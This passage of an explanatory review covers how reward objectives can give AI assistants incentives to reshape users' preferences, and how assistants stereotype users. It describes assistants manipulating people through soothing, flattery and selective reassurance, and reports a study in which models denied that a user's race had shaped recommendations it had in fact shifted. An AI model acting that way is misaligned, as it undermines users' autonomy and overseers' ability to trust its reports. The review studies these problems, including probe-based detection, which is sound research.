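A myopic assistant avoids this because it optimizes reward only one step ahead. It has no incentive to accept a low rating now for higher ones later, so it doesn't soothe Alice. But it also can't plan a course of lessons, and it ignores delayed harm. For example, clickbait gets a high rating at first but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A myopic system keeps choosing it, while one that planned further ahead would stop. Carroll and colleagues conclude that neither a short nor a long planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

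Final reward judges the whole interaction by the desires the person has at the end. The argument for it is that people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But the person's earlier desires don't count, so the AI gains from any change that makes the person more approving by the end. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training language models on human comparisons, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore win a comparison by influencing the annotator through flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission.

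Initial reward, which counts the desires a user starts with, would protect Alice from being soothed, but it can keep people in views they would have outgrown. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, developers train a therapy chatbot on what its user, Charlie, wants at the start. If Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Retraining it on his newer preferences may not help, because by then the chatbot may have strengthened the old ones.

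An assistant that optimizes initial reward can even push someone away from the preferences that reward represents. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each further step of it at −10. An assistant that went by his original ratings would make him a poet and keep him one.

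Natural-shifts reward uses the desires a person would have had without the assistant. It would let Alice move on to her Friday burgers, because she would have done so anyway. It doesn't protect Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. Constrained real-time reward protects him by forbidding the assistant to alter how his preferences develop. But that rules out much of teaching and therapy, which work by changing people. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal plan under this objective is to do nothing.

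With privileged reward, designers pick the preferences they consider correct, such as those a person would have without her cognitive biases. This works if they choose well, but choosing Derek's ambition would again make him miserable. The approach also needs the same kind of normative assumption as inferring preferences from irrational behaviour.

Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means every self the person could become must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved on for any self without making things worse for another.

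ParetoUD rules out soothing Alice because health-minded Alice rates that plan at −9. It also rules out encouraging her because unbothered Alice rates that plan at −2, even though unbothered Alice would exist only if the assistant soothed her. Preferences that only manipulation could produce can therefore block help that Alice has asked for today. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD will often allow only inaction, and suggest that this may be a reason to reconsider building the system.

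The mathematics doesn't determine which self's desires should count. If Alice were recovering from an eating disorder, a good doctor might ease her worries about food, and every number in the example could stay the same. Carroll and colleagues find the same when they retell Bob's story, since the influence looks desirable in some versions.

Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also match the objectives only loosely to real training methods, listing training on human comparisons as similar to both final and myopic reward. But they make the problem easier than it is by assuming that the AI knows every θ and how its actions would change it. A real assistant would have to choose between versions of Alice while still guessing what each one wanted.

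### Values, reasons and roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the right set of preferences to satisfy, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, then "commensurates" the results by weighing them against each other, and then decides.

Alice might judge a burger by health, pleasure and convenience, and normally give health the most weight. She might order the burger because it's her birthday, while valuing health as much as ever, or because she has stopped caring about her health. Her order would be the same in both cases, but only the second involves a change that matters for next week's dinners. An assistant that knew her reasons could tell which had happened, and whether it was reminding her of a value or weakening it.

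People can't always put their values on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. A reward function can't represent this because it must score one option higher or score both equally.

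Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward-based training for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price, but think it suits a general assistant much less well. Giving the assistant a different reward function for each context creates an incentive to keep the user in contexts where reward is easy to earn. For example, an assistant that got higher ratings for jokes than for tax advice would have an incentive to steer conversations away from tax.

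One remedy they suggest is to give the assistant no ranking between outcomes in different contexts, so that it would try to do well whether it was telling jokes or helping with tax, without preferring either task. They say it is unclear how developers could train this into large systems.

They propose aligning general assistants with the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. Other AI systems would have standards suited to their own roles. For Alice, such a standard might require the assistant to remind her of her earlier request and forbid it from influencing her worries to make her orders easier to satisfy. The assistant could then act without first deciding which version of Alice is the real one.

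The standard must still specify when a later request cancels an earlier one, and people will disagree about that. The advantage of a public rule is that they could argue about it before it applied to them, whereas Alice can't easily object to an objective hidden in a training process.

### Does satisfying preferences protect people from paternalism?

Defenders of preference satisfaction can reply that it keeps the assistant from imposing someone else's idea of a good life. Alice can state a request and see whether the assistant has followed it. Her "deeper values" are partly a theory about her, and the theory may be wrong, as it was when a system treated the man's evenings of cooking with friends as a problem. An assistant that acted on such a theory could overrule him for his own good. One company's view of what is good for people could also affect millions of users at once.

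This is a good reason to follow requests about a person's own life. If Alice has thought about it and wants a burger, an assistant that refuses for her own good treats her like a child.

The objection to paternalism is a poor defence of maximising Alice's satisfaction over time. In the two-month example, the assistant could wait until Alice is unbothered and asks for the burger, then order it. It would never refuse her, but it would have decided what she asked for. Someone who objects to paternalism has at least as much reason to object to this as to a refusal, because Alice would notice a refusal.

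Alice's original instruction makes the case harder, because she asked the assistant to refuse. Following the instruction would overrule what she wants now, but dropping it would defeat its purpose, which was to hold when she was tempted. The assistant could ask at the start how she wants to be able to cancel it, perhaps immediately or after a day's delay. A delay would give some weight to both her earlier and later wishes, provided the assistant didn't spend the day trying to change her mind.

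### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic-reward model but reject the idea that influence is bad in itself. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test and would probably be its usual recommendation. They argue that an AI that people use for years will change them somehow, so designers should decide which kinds of change to allow.

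Their model divides a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, and it represents her beliefs separately. It also distinguishes the AI's actions from the "interaction structure", meaning how the system presents information and asks for input. Designers and institutions control this structure, so if Alice orders more burgers because a button for them appears first, whoever designed the screen is responsible.

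The AI then tries to improve the person's wellbeing, subject to five limits. Alice's case tests whether these limits would stop the AI from soothing her.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers of Alice's preferences. Her craving for burgers conflicts with her commitment to health, and encouragement may prolong that conflict. Soothing could end it by removing the commitment. Kanwal and Tran intend practical goals to give way to deeper commitments, but their formula measures only the amount of disagreement, so soothing would still meet the requirement.

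*Reflective endorsement* limits how much Alice would regret the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end. Unbothered Alice regrets nothing, so this limit has the same weakness as final reward and allows soothing. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a longer window, which would help only if the window included Alice before the change.

*Bounded influence* limits how far the assistant can shift the user from where she would have been under some baseline. For a teaching assistant, the baseline could be a human tutor rather than inaction, which would permit the changes that good teaching brings about. This improves on objectives that penalize every change.

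The formula adds up the gap between the two versions of Alice over time. Suppose her concern for her health would be 8 out of 10 under the baseline. Lowering it to 7 for ten months uses 10 units of the influence budget, and so does lowering it to 3 for two months, although the second seems much more drastic. Kanwal and Tran add a cap, which they describe as a limit on the speed of change. As written, the cap limits the size of the gap at each moment, so the assistant couldn't move her beyond the cap but could move her all the way to it in a single step. Limiting how much the gap can grow from one step to the next would fix that.

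*Epistemic integrity* forbids the assistant from making her factual beliefs less accurate, at least where they affect her preferences. This would rule out telling her that burgers won't affect her condition. It might not rule out reassurance that is true but selective, such as frequently reminding her that one burger does little harm.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the assistant to keep the user's options open when it is unsure what she wants. For example, it could save her original instruction and make it easy to restore.

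Bounded influence is therefore the main protection against honest but self-serving persuasion, but it requires someone to choose a baseline and a budget. Kanwal and Tran leave both choices open, say that their five limits are only one possible set, and offer no experiment. Their proposal would require designers to state how much they are willing to change people, but designers would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

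### Evidence that systems change what people want

Kanwal and Tran cite several studies as evidence that this problem already exists. One, an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, found that changing what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. Kanwal and Tran give the number of people but not the size of the effect, which could be tiny. If researchers split that many people into two equal groups, they could reliably detect a difference of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, far too small for anyone to notice. A change in the emotions people express also doesn't show that their desires changed.

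Before the 2018 US election, a trial randomly assigned some people to give up Facebook. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. Because the assignment was random, leaving Facebook probably caused these changes. But participants lost their friends' posts and the adverts as well as the recommendations, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm.

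Other research that Kanwal and Tran cite found that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike over time without making them more satisfied overall. That satisfaction didn't rise counts against the idea that recommenders simply help people discover what they like. But people's tastes may not have converged, since people can choose similar things only because the system shows them similar things.

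The most direct comparison so far for assistants is the GATE study, which found no sign that GPT-4's questions had shifted people's judgements. Those conversations were brief, so they are weak evidence of what months of advice would do.

Psychology gives some idea of who would be easiest to influence. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A first-time hiker with no opinion about boot soles is therefore easier to influence than someone who has bought five pairs. Wording can also change what people prefer. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent.

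Some of the changes an assistant causes in a user's desires are improvements. Kanwal and Tran found that mistaken theories about learning can shape students' preferences about education, and that correcting the mistakes changes those preferences. A measured shift in preferences therefore doesn't show that an assistant did anything wrong.

To test Alice's case, researchers would randomly assign people to different assistants for several months and ask them before, during and after that period what they want. They would need to follow up after people had stopped using the assistant, to distinguish lasting changes from going along with suggestions. They should also track individuals, so that opposite changes don't cancel out in the average.

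### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers have to guide their assistants without waiting for such evidence. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which tells Claude to attend to a user's final goals, autonomy and wellbeing as well as her immediate desires. If a user asks for help with one bug, she probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. If she wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it her way.

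The constitution tells Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It allows forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can write it for her. But if she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude shouldn't do everything for her. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

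For Alice, the result of the test of endorsement on reflection depends on whether she reflects before or after the assistant has soothed her. The constitution partly deals with this by treating flattery and manipulation as corrosive, however satisfied the user ends up. It also calls moralising disrespectful, so Claude couldn't lecture her about her burger order. A sensible course, then, is to mention her earlier request once and respect her decision. The constitution doesn't settle whether her instruction to refuse should bind her later self.

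On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

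Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains several of these values. Users direct the model's work, within limits set by OpenAI and by the developers of each application. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to judge an assistant by the standards of its role. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how the model should use conversations and memories to infer what a person intends and prefers.

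Soothing Alice to make her easier to please would be hard to reconcile with strengthening her ability to choose. Following her intent gives the assistant less guidance about the burger, because she meant both her earlier instruction to refuse the order and the order itself.

Both documents set out what the developers want, and Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are too obvious, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which the same person sincerely gives two conflicting instructions, months apart, would test the rules better.

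## How much does a single attribute say about a person?

An assistant has no choices, corrections or past conversations to learn from when someone first uses it. It may have only a name, a job title or a guess at the user's age. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, dealt with the same problem in Grundy, a program that recommended novels. A person who asks a librarian for books on China might be a child who has just seen a TV programme, a tourist or a scholar, and the librarian forms an impression of them before answering. Grundy couldn't see its users, and Rich wanted it to ask few questions, so it relied on stereotypes.

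### How Grundy chose a novel

A stereotype in Grundy was a list of characteristics that tend to go together. Each characteristic had a value, often on a scale from −5 to 5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The "sports person" stereotype, for example, predicted a love of thrills (value 5, confidence 700), a strong dislike of romance (−5, 500) and slightly below-average education (−2, 500).

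Grundy made a recommendation in four steps:

1. It asked for the user's name and a few words of self-description. Either could trigger a stereotype, so "John" triggered "man".
2. It combined the stereotypes. If two of them disagreed about a characteristic on the numerical scale, it averaged their values, giving more weight to higher ratings, and lowered its confidence.
3. It picked one unusual characteristic that it was fairly sure of, gathered books to match, and chose the one that best fitted the user overall.
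4. It described the book and asked whether it sounded good. If the user said no, it asked about its reasons for the choice until it found one that was wrong.

In a sample conversation, a user called John Greene describes himself as Jewish, among other things. Grundy infers that he is politically liberal and interested in religion, and suggests a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun, which he turns down. Grundy asks whether the problem was the characters, the romance or the politics, and learns that he isn't interested in religious questions. It drops that inference, and he likes the sound of its last suggestion, *The Crying of Lot 49*.

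Rich tested Grundy with 23 people. They thought 102 of its 141 suggestions (72%) sounded good, compared with 54 of 114 books chosen at random (47%).

That gap doesn't show how much the stereotypes contributed. Grundy described its own choices by the features it predicted the user would like, but described the random books by features picked at random, so some of the advantage may have come from the descriptions. It also learned from people's reactions to particular books. Many of its stereotypes came from words people chose to describe themselves, and calling yourself an intellectual is closer to stating a preference than being named John is.

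### Why Rich made the stereotypes revisable

Rich had almost no data when she wrote the stereotypes, and she didn't want to tie the program forever to "the prejudices of its designer". So when Grundy learned something about a user, it updated its model of that user and slightly adjusted the stereotypes behind its prediction. The "man" stereotype initially predicted a taste for very fast, suspenseful books. The values for speed and suspense both fell considerably during the test, because the men who used Grundy were mostly intellectuals who also liked philosophical novels and classics.

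Even an accurate stereotype has exceptions. Grundy's stereotypes predicted that ten of the users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them were. The tenth fitted three stereotypes that predicted the interest (scientist, artist and contemplative), but said he was definitely not interested. People often differ too much for a model of one typical user to be enough, as Rich argued in *Users are individuals* (1983).

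Acting on a stereotype can also keep a system from collecting evidence that the stereotype is wrong. Rich noted that Grundy's early inferences had a larger effect than later ones because they influenced what it asked and observed next. If a program assumes that men dislike romance and never suggests any to them, men who like it won't get the chance to correct the assumption.

### When group information helps

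Group information is most useful when a request is ambiguous and the system has no other information to help interpret it. Weber and Castillo combined searches from a major US search engine with the birth year, gender and postcode of 28 million users. In one of their examples, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The demographics of web search* (2010), women in the United States who searched for "wagner" typically wanted the composer, while men were more likely to want a company that makes paint sprayers. A search engine that has only a user's gender can reasonably use it to decide which result to put first. It should still show both, so that anyone it has misjudged can find the right result a line or two down.

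Knowing who is searching can seem more useful for predicting clicks than it is. In *Entropy of Search Logs*, Mei and Church (2008) estimated the uncertainty about which page someone will click. Given only the query, it was 2.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between about seven equally likely pages. Adding the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, reduced it to 1.2 bits, or just over two pages. But they calculated this from clicks already in the log, where a click looks perfectly predictable if the address sent that query only once. They acknowledge that predicting new clicks would be harder.

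One proposed method, called backoff, mixes predictions based on the individual with predictions based on larger and larger groups of similar users. In a test that grouped people whose IP addresses began with the same numbers, backoff worked better than relying on the individual's data alone, which was often too sparse, and better than not personalising at all.

### One choice against one group label

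Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B like jazz, and the groups are the same size. If an assistant knows only which group someone belongs to, its best guess is that a member of A likes jazz and a member of B doesn't. This guess is wrong for 40% of people. Without knowing the group, it would be wrong for 50%, so knowing the group helps a little.

Now suppose the assistant sees whether each person opens an article about a jazz festival. Of those who like jazz, 80% open it, compared with 20% of those who don't, so people who like jazz are four times as likely to open it. For a member of A, the odds of liking jazz start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Opening the article multiplies the odds by 4, giving 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. Ignoring it divides the odds by 4, giving a probability of 27%. The table shows the probability that someone likes jazz after various choices, assuming that each choice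 is independent evidence.

| What the person did | Member of A | Member of B | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Opened one jazz article | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| Opened two | 96% | 91% | 5 |
| Opened three | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| Ignored one | 27% | 14% | 13 |
| Opened one and ignored one | 60% | 40% | 20 |

After seeing each person make a single choice, the assistant should guess that everyone who opened the article likes jazz and everyone who ignored it doesn't. It will be wrong for 20% of people. Knowing people's groups wouldn't change any of its guesses, so the group label no longer helps with that decision.

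The label can still matter if someone's choices conflict, if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, or if the choice is very weak evidence. In this example, a choice outweighs the label only if it is more than 1.5 times as likely to come from one kind of person as from the other. If several clicks in one evening have the same cause, they count for less than the table suggests.

These results depend on the assistant knowing the true size of the difference between the groups. If it believed that 80% of A and 20% of B liked jazz, it would estimate a 50% chance that a member of A who ignored the article liked jazz, instead of 27%. It would also need more contrary evidence to revise that estimate. People often overestimate differences between groups too. *Break Out of a Pigeonhole* (Ahn and Lin, 2023) cites research in which people thought that men's and women's tastes in films differed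 more than they did.

A label this weak also leaves the assistant with good reason to ask, by the value-of-information rule, if the question is easy to answer.

### Demographics compared with behaviour

Studies of recommender systems suggest the same, although few measure the value of a demographic label on its own. *Discovering the Impact of Knowledge in Recommender Systems* (Amini, Ibrahim and Othman, 2011) reviews earlier work and reports that recommendations based on demographics are less accurate than those based on the content a person likes or on similar users' ratings, but it doesn't give figures.

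Demographics also seem to explain less than behaviour does about who gets good recommendations. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, trained one system on the listening records of about 359,000 Last.fm users and another on ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users. The best predictor of recommendation quality was how much someone had used the service, followed by how popular their choices were, with age and gender lower. Quality was worse for women and older people, perhaps partly because, at least on Last.fm, they tended to use the service less. But people may also stop using a service because it recommends things they don't like. Neither system used demographics to make recommendations, so the study can't show how much they would have helped.

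Hwang and colleagues (2023) had language models predict people's opinions in surveys. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the 2023 study, three closely related past opinions worked as well as a combination of demographics, political ideology and 16 randomly chosen past opinions. Hwang and colleagues also found that people with the same demographics agreed only moderately, at around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

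A label adds little to a long history partly because the history already contains much of the same information. In *Inferring the Demographics of Search Users*, Bi, Shokouhi and colleagues could infer people's age, gender, and political and religious views from their searches. So deleting the label from a user's record doesn't stop a system from treating that user as a typical member of a group.

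### Stereotyping without a label

A recommender system can make people's tastes look more typical than they are, even if it learns only from ratings. Ahn and Lin call this system-induced stereotyping. Guo and colleagues found a similar failure, in which a system using a single vector per user couldn't recommend certain items together. Ahn and Lin's concern, however, is how far each person's recommendations differ from the average.

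Ahn and Lin worked out how each user's favourite films were divided among 18 genres, and measured how far that mix was from the average user's. They then did the same for the films each system recommended. Their score for the whole system is:

Stereotyping = 1 − (average distance in recommendations / average distance in real tastes)

The stereotyping score is 0.5 if people's recommendations differ from the average half as much as their real tastes do, and zero if there is no overall stereotyping.

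One study tested five algorithms on 562,800 favourable ratings by 5,180 MovieLens users. The simplest, which recommends films that similar users liked, stereotyped people the most. Users with unusual tastes got recommendations closer to the average, often with a wider mix of genres than they wanted. A horror fan might get a few comedies because most people like comedies. All five algorithms stereotyped older users more than younger ones, while the results for gender varied by algorithm.

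Some of the effect on unusual users comes from how Ahn and Lin measured it. Each person's stereotyping score is how far their real tastes are from the average minus how far their recommendations are from it, so people with more unusual tastes will tend to score higher. Some of them also look unusual only by chance, because they have rated few films. It makes sense to move these users' recommendations towards the average, just as an assistant shouldn't read too much into one dinner.

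Even so, the pull towards the average was at least partly avoidable. When Ahn and Lin gave the stereotyped users more weight in the training data, stereotyping fell and recommendations improved. This suggests that a shortage of information about these users was not the only cause, because the reweighting added no new ratings.

### What simulated people reveal about a model's assumptions

Language models can answer a survey as if they were a person described to them, called a persona. Companies sell these simulated answers as a cheap substitute for real surveys. Comparing the simulated answers with real ones also shows what a model assumes about people from a short description.

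Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) created 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, for *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. Each persona also had a written description of the individual. GPT-6 Sol chose a first and second answer for each persona from the options in real survey questions. Two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region gave the identical pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people who matched on the same attributes.

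A forecaster who knew only those four attributes should make the same best guess for everyone who shared them, so giving similar people the same answer isn't necessarily a mistake. But the model was also wrong about how the groups differed. In a simpler version with two options per question, Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between demographic groups. The model correctly identified which group favoured an option more in 49 cases, reversed the order in 51 and predicted a tie in the other ten. For example, only 32% of its personas aged 60 and over preferred stricter environmental penalties to voluntary action, the lowest share of any age group. In the real survey, 53% of that age group preferred stricter penalties, compared with 49% of people aged 19 to 29.

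Demographic information still brought the answers closer to those of the population as a whole. The average error was 41 percentage points with no persona, 30 with the four attributes, and 31 when the individual descriptions were added. The models also did better on a 2017 poll about two nuclear reactors, where they received each person's party affiliation and occupation as well as their age, sex and province. When support in two real groups differed by more than five points, the models usually identified the more supportive group, but their estimates of each group's support were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

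In a larger study, *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries, then compared each persona's answers to 15 questions about attitudes with the real person's answers. The profiles contained much more than a single attribute, including each person's country and personal values, but they explained only 19% of the variation in real people's answers. Using the full profile to predict someone's answer would reduce the typical error by only about 10% compared with guessing the average.

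The models treated the profile as far more informative than it was. Differences between profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in people's real answers, but they produced variation equal to 62% of that total in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. The correlation with the actual person's answers was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, while a perfect prediction from the same profile would have reached about 0.44. Most of what makes people's answers differ was therefore missing from the profile, and the models also made poor use of the information it did contain.

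Removing an attribute didn't always stop a model from relying on a stereotype. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential attribute for a question, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Removing the top three cut the profile's influence by about half. An assistant that ignored a user's gender might rely more on her job. Both models are now old, but GPT-6 Sol's results suggest that newer models still exaggerate how alike similar people are.

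### When do persona attributes help?

Fröhling and colleagues tested six open-weight models on four surveys from the United States and Germany. For each question, they gave the models five attributes of every respondent and compared the overall spread of predicted answers with that of the real answers.

Predictions with attributes were closer to the real answers on questions that divided people than on questions where most people agreed, while predictions without attributes showed the opposite pattern. A language model's default answer tends towards the majority view, so it is often right when nearly everyone agrees, and extra details may only make it less accurate. An assistant therefore has little reason to consider a user's background when almost everyone would want the same answer, as with a request to fix a spelling mistake.

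Attributes most strongly correlated with the answer in real survey data worked better than those the language models selected. Even Llama 3.3 70B, one of the largest models, chose the same attribute as most important in only 58% of repeated attempts. Other research that Fröhling and colleagues cite found that irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, reduced performance on some tasks by up to 30 percentage points. So an assistant shouldn't assume that a personal detail is harmless to include, or that it can tell which details matter.

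These results are weaker support for personalisation than they might seem. The attributes could be any earlier survey answers, and in the German general survey only 52 of 582 variables were demographic. Fröhling and colleagues also scored the models on whole populations, so a model could get the right percentage of people in favour while assigning that view to the wrong people. That may be good enough for polling, but an assistant with one user needs to get that person's view right.

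### Jobs, diagnoses and hobbies

Non-demographic labels can mislead in the same way. Grundy inferred that people who didn't watch television were probably educated and serious, with a rating of 800 out of 1,000. Rich added a note to the rule that someone might be unable to afford a television.

An attribute can be strong evidence about one question and weak evidence about another. If a woman has coeliac disease, an assistant can be sure that she shouldn't eat ordinary bread. If she is a nurse, she almost certainly knows what a cannula is. But the assistant can't infer much from either fact about whether she likes long answers or where she wants to go on holiday. And if she asks for a leaflet about diabetes for her father, her job is a bad guide to how technical it should be, because he is the one who will read it.

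It is also easy to confuse what is distinctive about a group with what is typical of it. Suppose 10% of software engineers enjoy chess puzzles, compared with 2% of other people. Engineers are five times as likely to enjoy them, but an assistant that offered a puzzle to every engineer would still be wrong nine times out of ten.

A single remembered interest is often weaker evidence still, because the assistant has to guess both whether the person has the interest and whether it predicts the preference in question. Suppose a man once asked about a chess opening, and there is a 60% chance that he plays regularly rather than, say, helping his niece. If 30% of regular players would like a chess analogy in an explanation of mortgages, and nobody else would, the chance that he would like one is only 18%. Grundy accounted for this kind of uncertainty: when one stereotype triggered another, the second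 one's rating depended on the system's confidence in the first and on how often the two went together. If the man asks for a chess analogy, the assistant no longer needs to infer that preference from his apparent interest in chess.

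## Do language-model assistants stereotype their users?

A language model can guess a user's gender or race from a hobby, much as it might guess from one chess question that the user wants chess analogies. Implicit personalisation is when a model changes its answers because of traits it has guessed from cues in the conversation, such as a name, a dialect, a favourite food or an organisation the user mentions. Users usually can't see the guess, so they don't know there is anything to correct.

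### When does a different answer count as stereotyping?

Suppose Ashley and Brian have the same qualifications and job offer, and each asks an assistant what salary to request. If it regularly suggests less to people named Ashley, it is stereotyping them, because its answer depends on an identity cue that the request gives it no reason to use. It is also stereotyping if it relies on a guess about a user over what the user has said. For example, a man might introduce himself as a man and talk about designing clothes, and the assistant might then write a story about him in which he is a woman.

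Some users want an assistant to consider their identity. A student who asks which universities to apply to and adds "keep in mind, I am Black" probably wants her race considered, and historically Black colleges are a sensible suggestion. If she had only mentioned volunteering for a group that mainly serves Black communities, she would have given no sign that she wanted her race to affect the list, and she might not be Black.

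A cue can also be good evidence about something other than identity. Someone who loves miso soup may well enjoy other Japanese dishes, and a model that recommends them is simply using a stated preference. It becomes a problem if the model infers that the user is Asian and lets that affect its suggestions about where to live.

### Race in recommendations of universities and neighbourhoods

The student's request comes from *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024), an early test of whether models treat these situations differently. The researchers generated about 120,000 requests for universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and sent them to seven models. Some requests stated the user's race, some only hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, and the rest contained no cue. They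 then used US government data to calculate the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

Stating a race had a large effect for every group except White users. Mentioning an organisation or activity associated with a race had a smaller but consistently significant effect, and dialect had little or none.

The researchers also asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

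| Model | Request with no racial cue | Cue present, model denied using race | Cue present, model acknowledged using race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The denials were unreliable, since the recommendations in those cases had shifted by roughly three to seven percentage points. The much larger shifts in the last column came mostly from users who had stated their race. Models nearly always acknowledged race when a Black or Hispanic user had stated it, but at most 7.7% of the time when there was only a hint.

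Even if these denials aren't attempts to hide anything, asking the model is a poor way for a user to find out whether race affected the answer. A model answering the follow-up question has access to the conversation and its own list, but not to the list it would have given someone else, and a shift of a few points in an average can't be detected from a single list.

The models' explanations for their recommendations also contained stereotypes. Even when users described the same transport needs and differed only in dialect, models stressed buses and subways to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and access by car to Asian users. When users stated their race, models tended to tell Asian students about science and technology programmes and Black students about agricultural ones.

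Kantharuban and colleagues wrote all the requests themselves and didn't ask real people to judge the recommendations. A neighbourhood with more Black residents isn't automatically better or worse for a Black user, so the study shows that race changed the answers but doesn't show how often people would have welcomed the change.

### How researchers detect a model's guess about a user

A model may guess a user's group without the guess affecting its answers, so looking only at the answers can miss it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, also looked for guesses inside three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 conversations covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. Each conversation opened with an introduction that either stated the user's group or left it out. The user then mentioned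 six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypically associated with a group.

One of their tools was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It gives each group its own set of weights and calculates:

Score for a group = sum of (weight × activation) + a constant

The probe's reading is the group with the highest score. The researchers trained the probes on introductions, some with no demographic information, so that "no information" was also a possible reading. To take a reading later, they inserted the words "I think the gender of this user is" and ran the probe on the resulting activations.

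They also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. If the model gives "female" a probability of 1/2 as the next word and "male" a probability of 1/8, their surprisals are 1 bit and 3 bits. A lower surprisal means the model gives the word a higher probability.

When users mentioned stereotypically Asian items without stating their race, the probe on Gemma classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Asking the models directly would not have revealed this, because they named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers to questions such as "What is my race?" The guess appeared in responses to other requests. After one of the conversations with Asian stereotypes, the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user attending a festival from their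 culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating their identity gave users some protection from stereotyping, but didn't always prevent it. When a user stated one gender and then mentioned hobbies or other items associated with another, the probe on Llama predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The share of Gemma's answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender instead of the stated one also rose, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the genders involved. This increase applies to requests where gender was relevant, not to requests in general.

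Probe readings are weaker evidence than the models' answers. The probes were nearly perfect on introductions like those they were trained on, but later in neutral conversations they tended to classify Llama's and Gemma's users as children. Nothing in the conversations suggested that. Either the models inferred this without evidence, or the probes were detecting something other than age.

A model may infer a user's demographics accurately without using them in its answers. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models taking speech as input could accurately classify a speaker's gender from their voice, but mostly answered as if they had received text with no demographic information. They personalised far more when told the speaker's gender outright.

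Better-matched conversations would make it easier to isolate the effect of a cue. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses dialogues written by GPT-4o for 50 scenarios. Each scenario has versions with identity cues, versions that replace those cues with neutral details, and versions that state the identity. Even this design can't fully separate a guess about identity from a reasonable inference about taste, because a cue such as a favourite food is evidence of both.

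### Steering a model's activations

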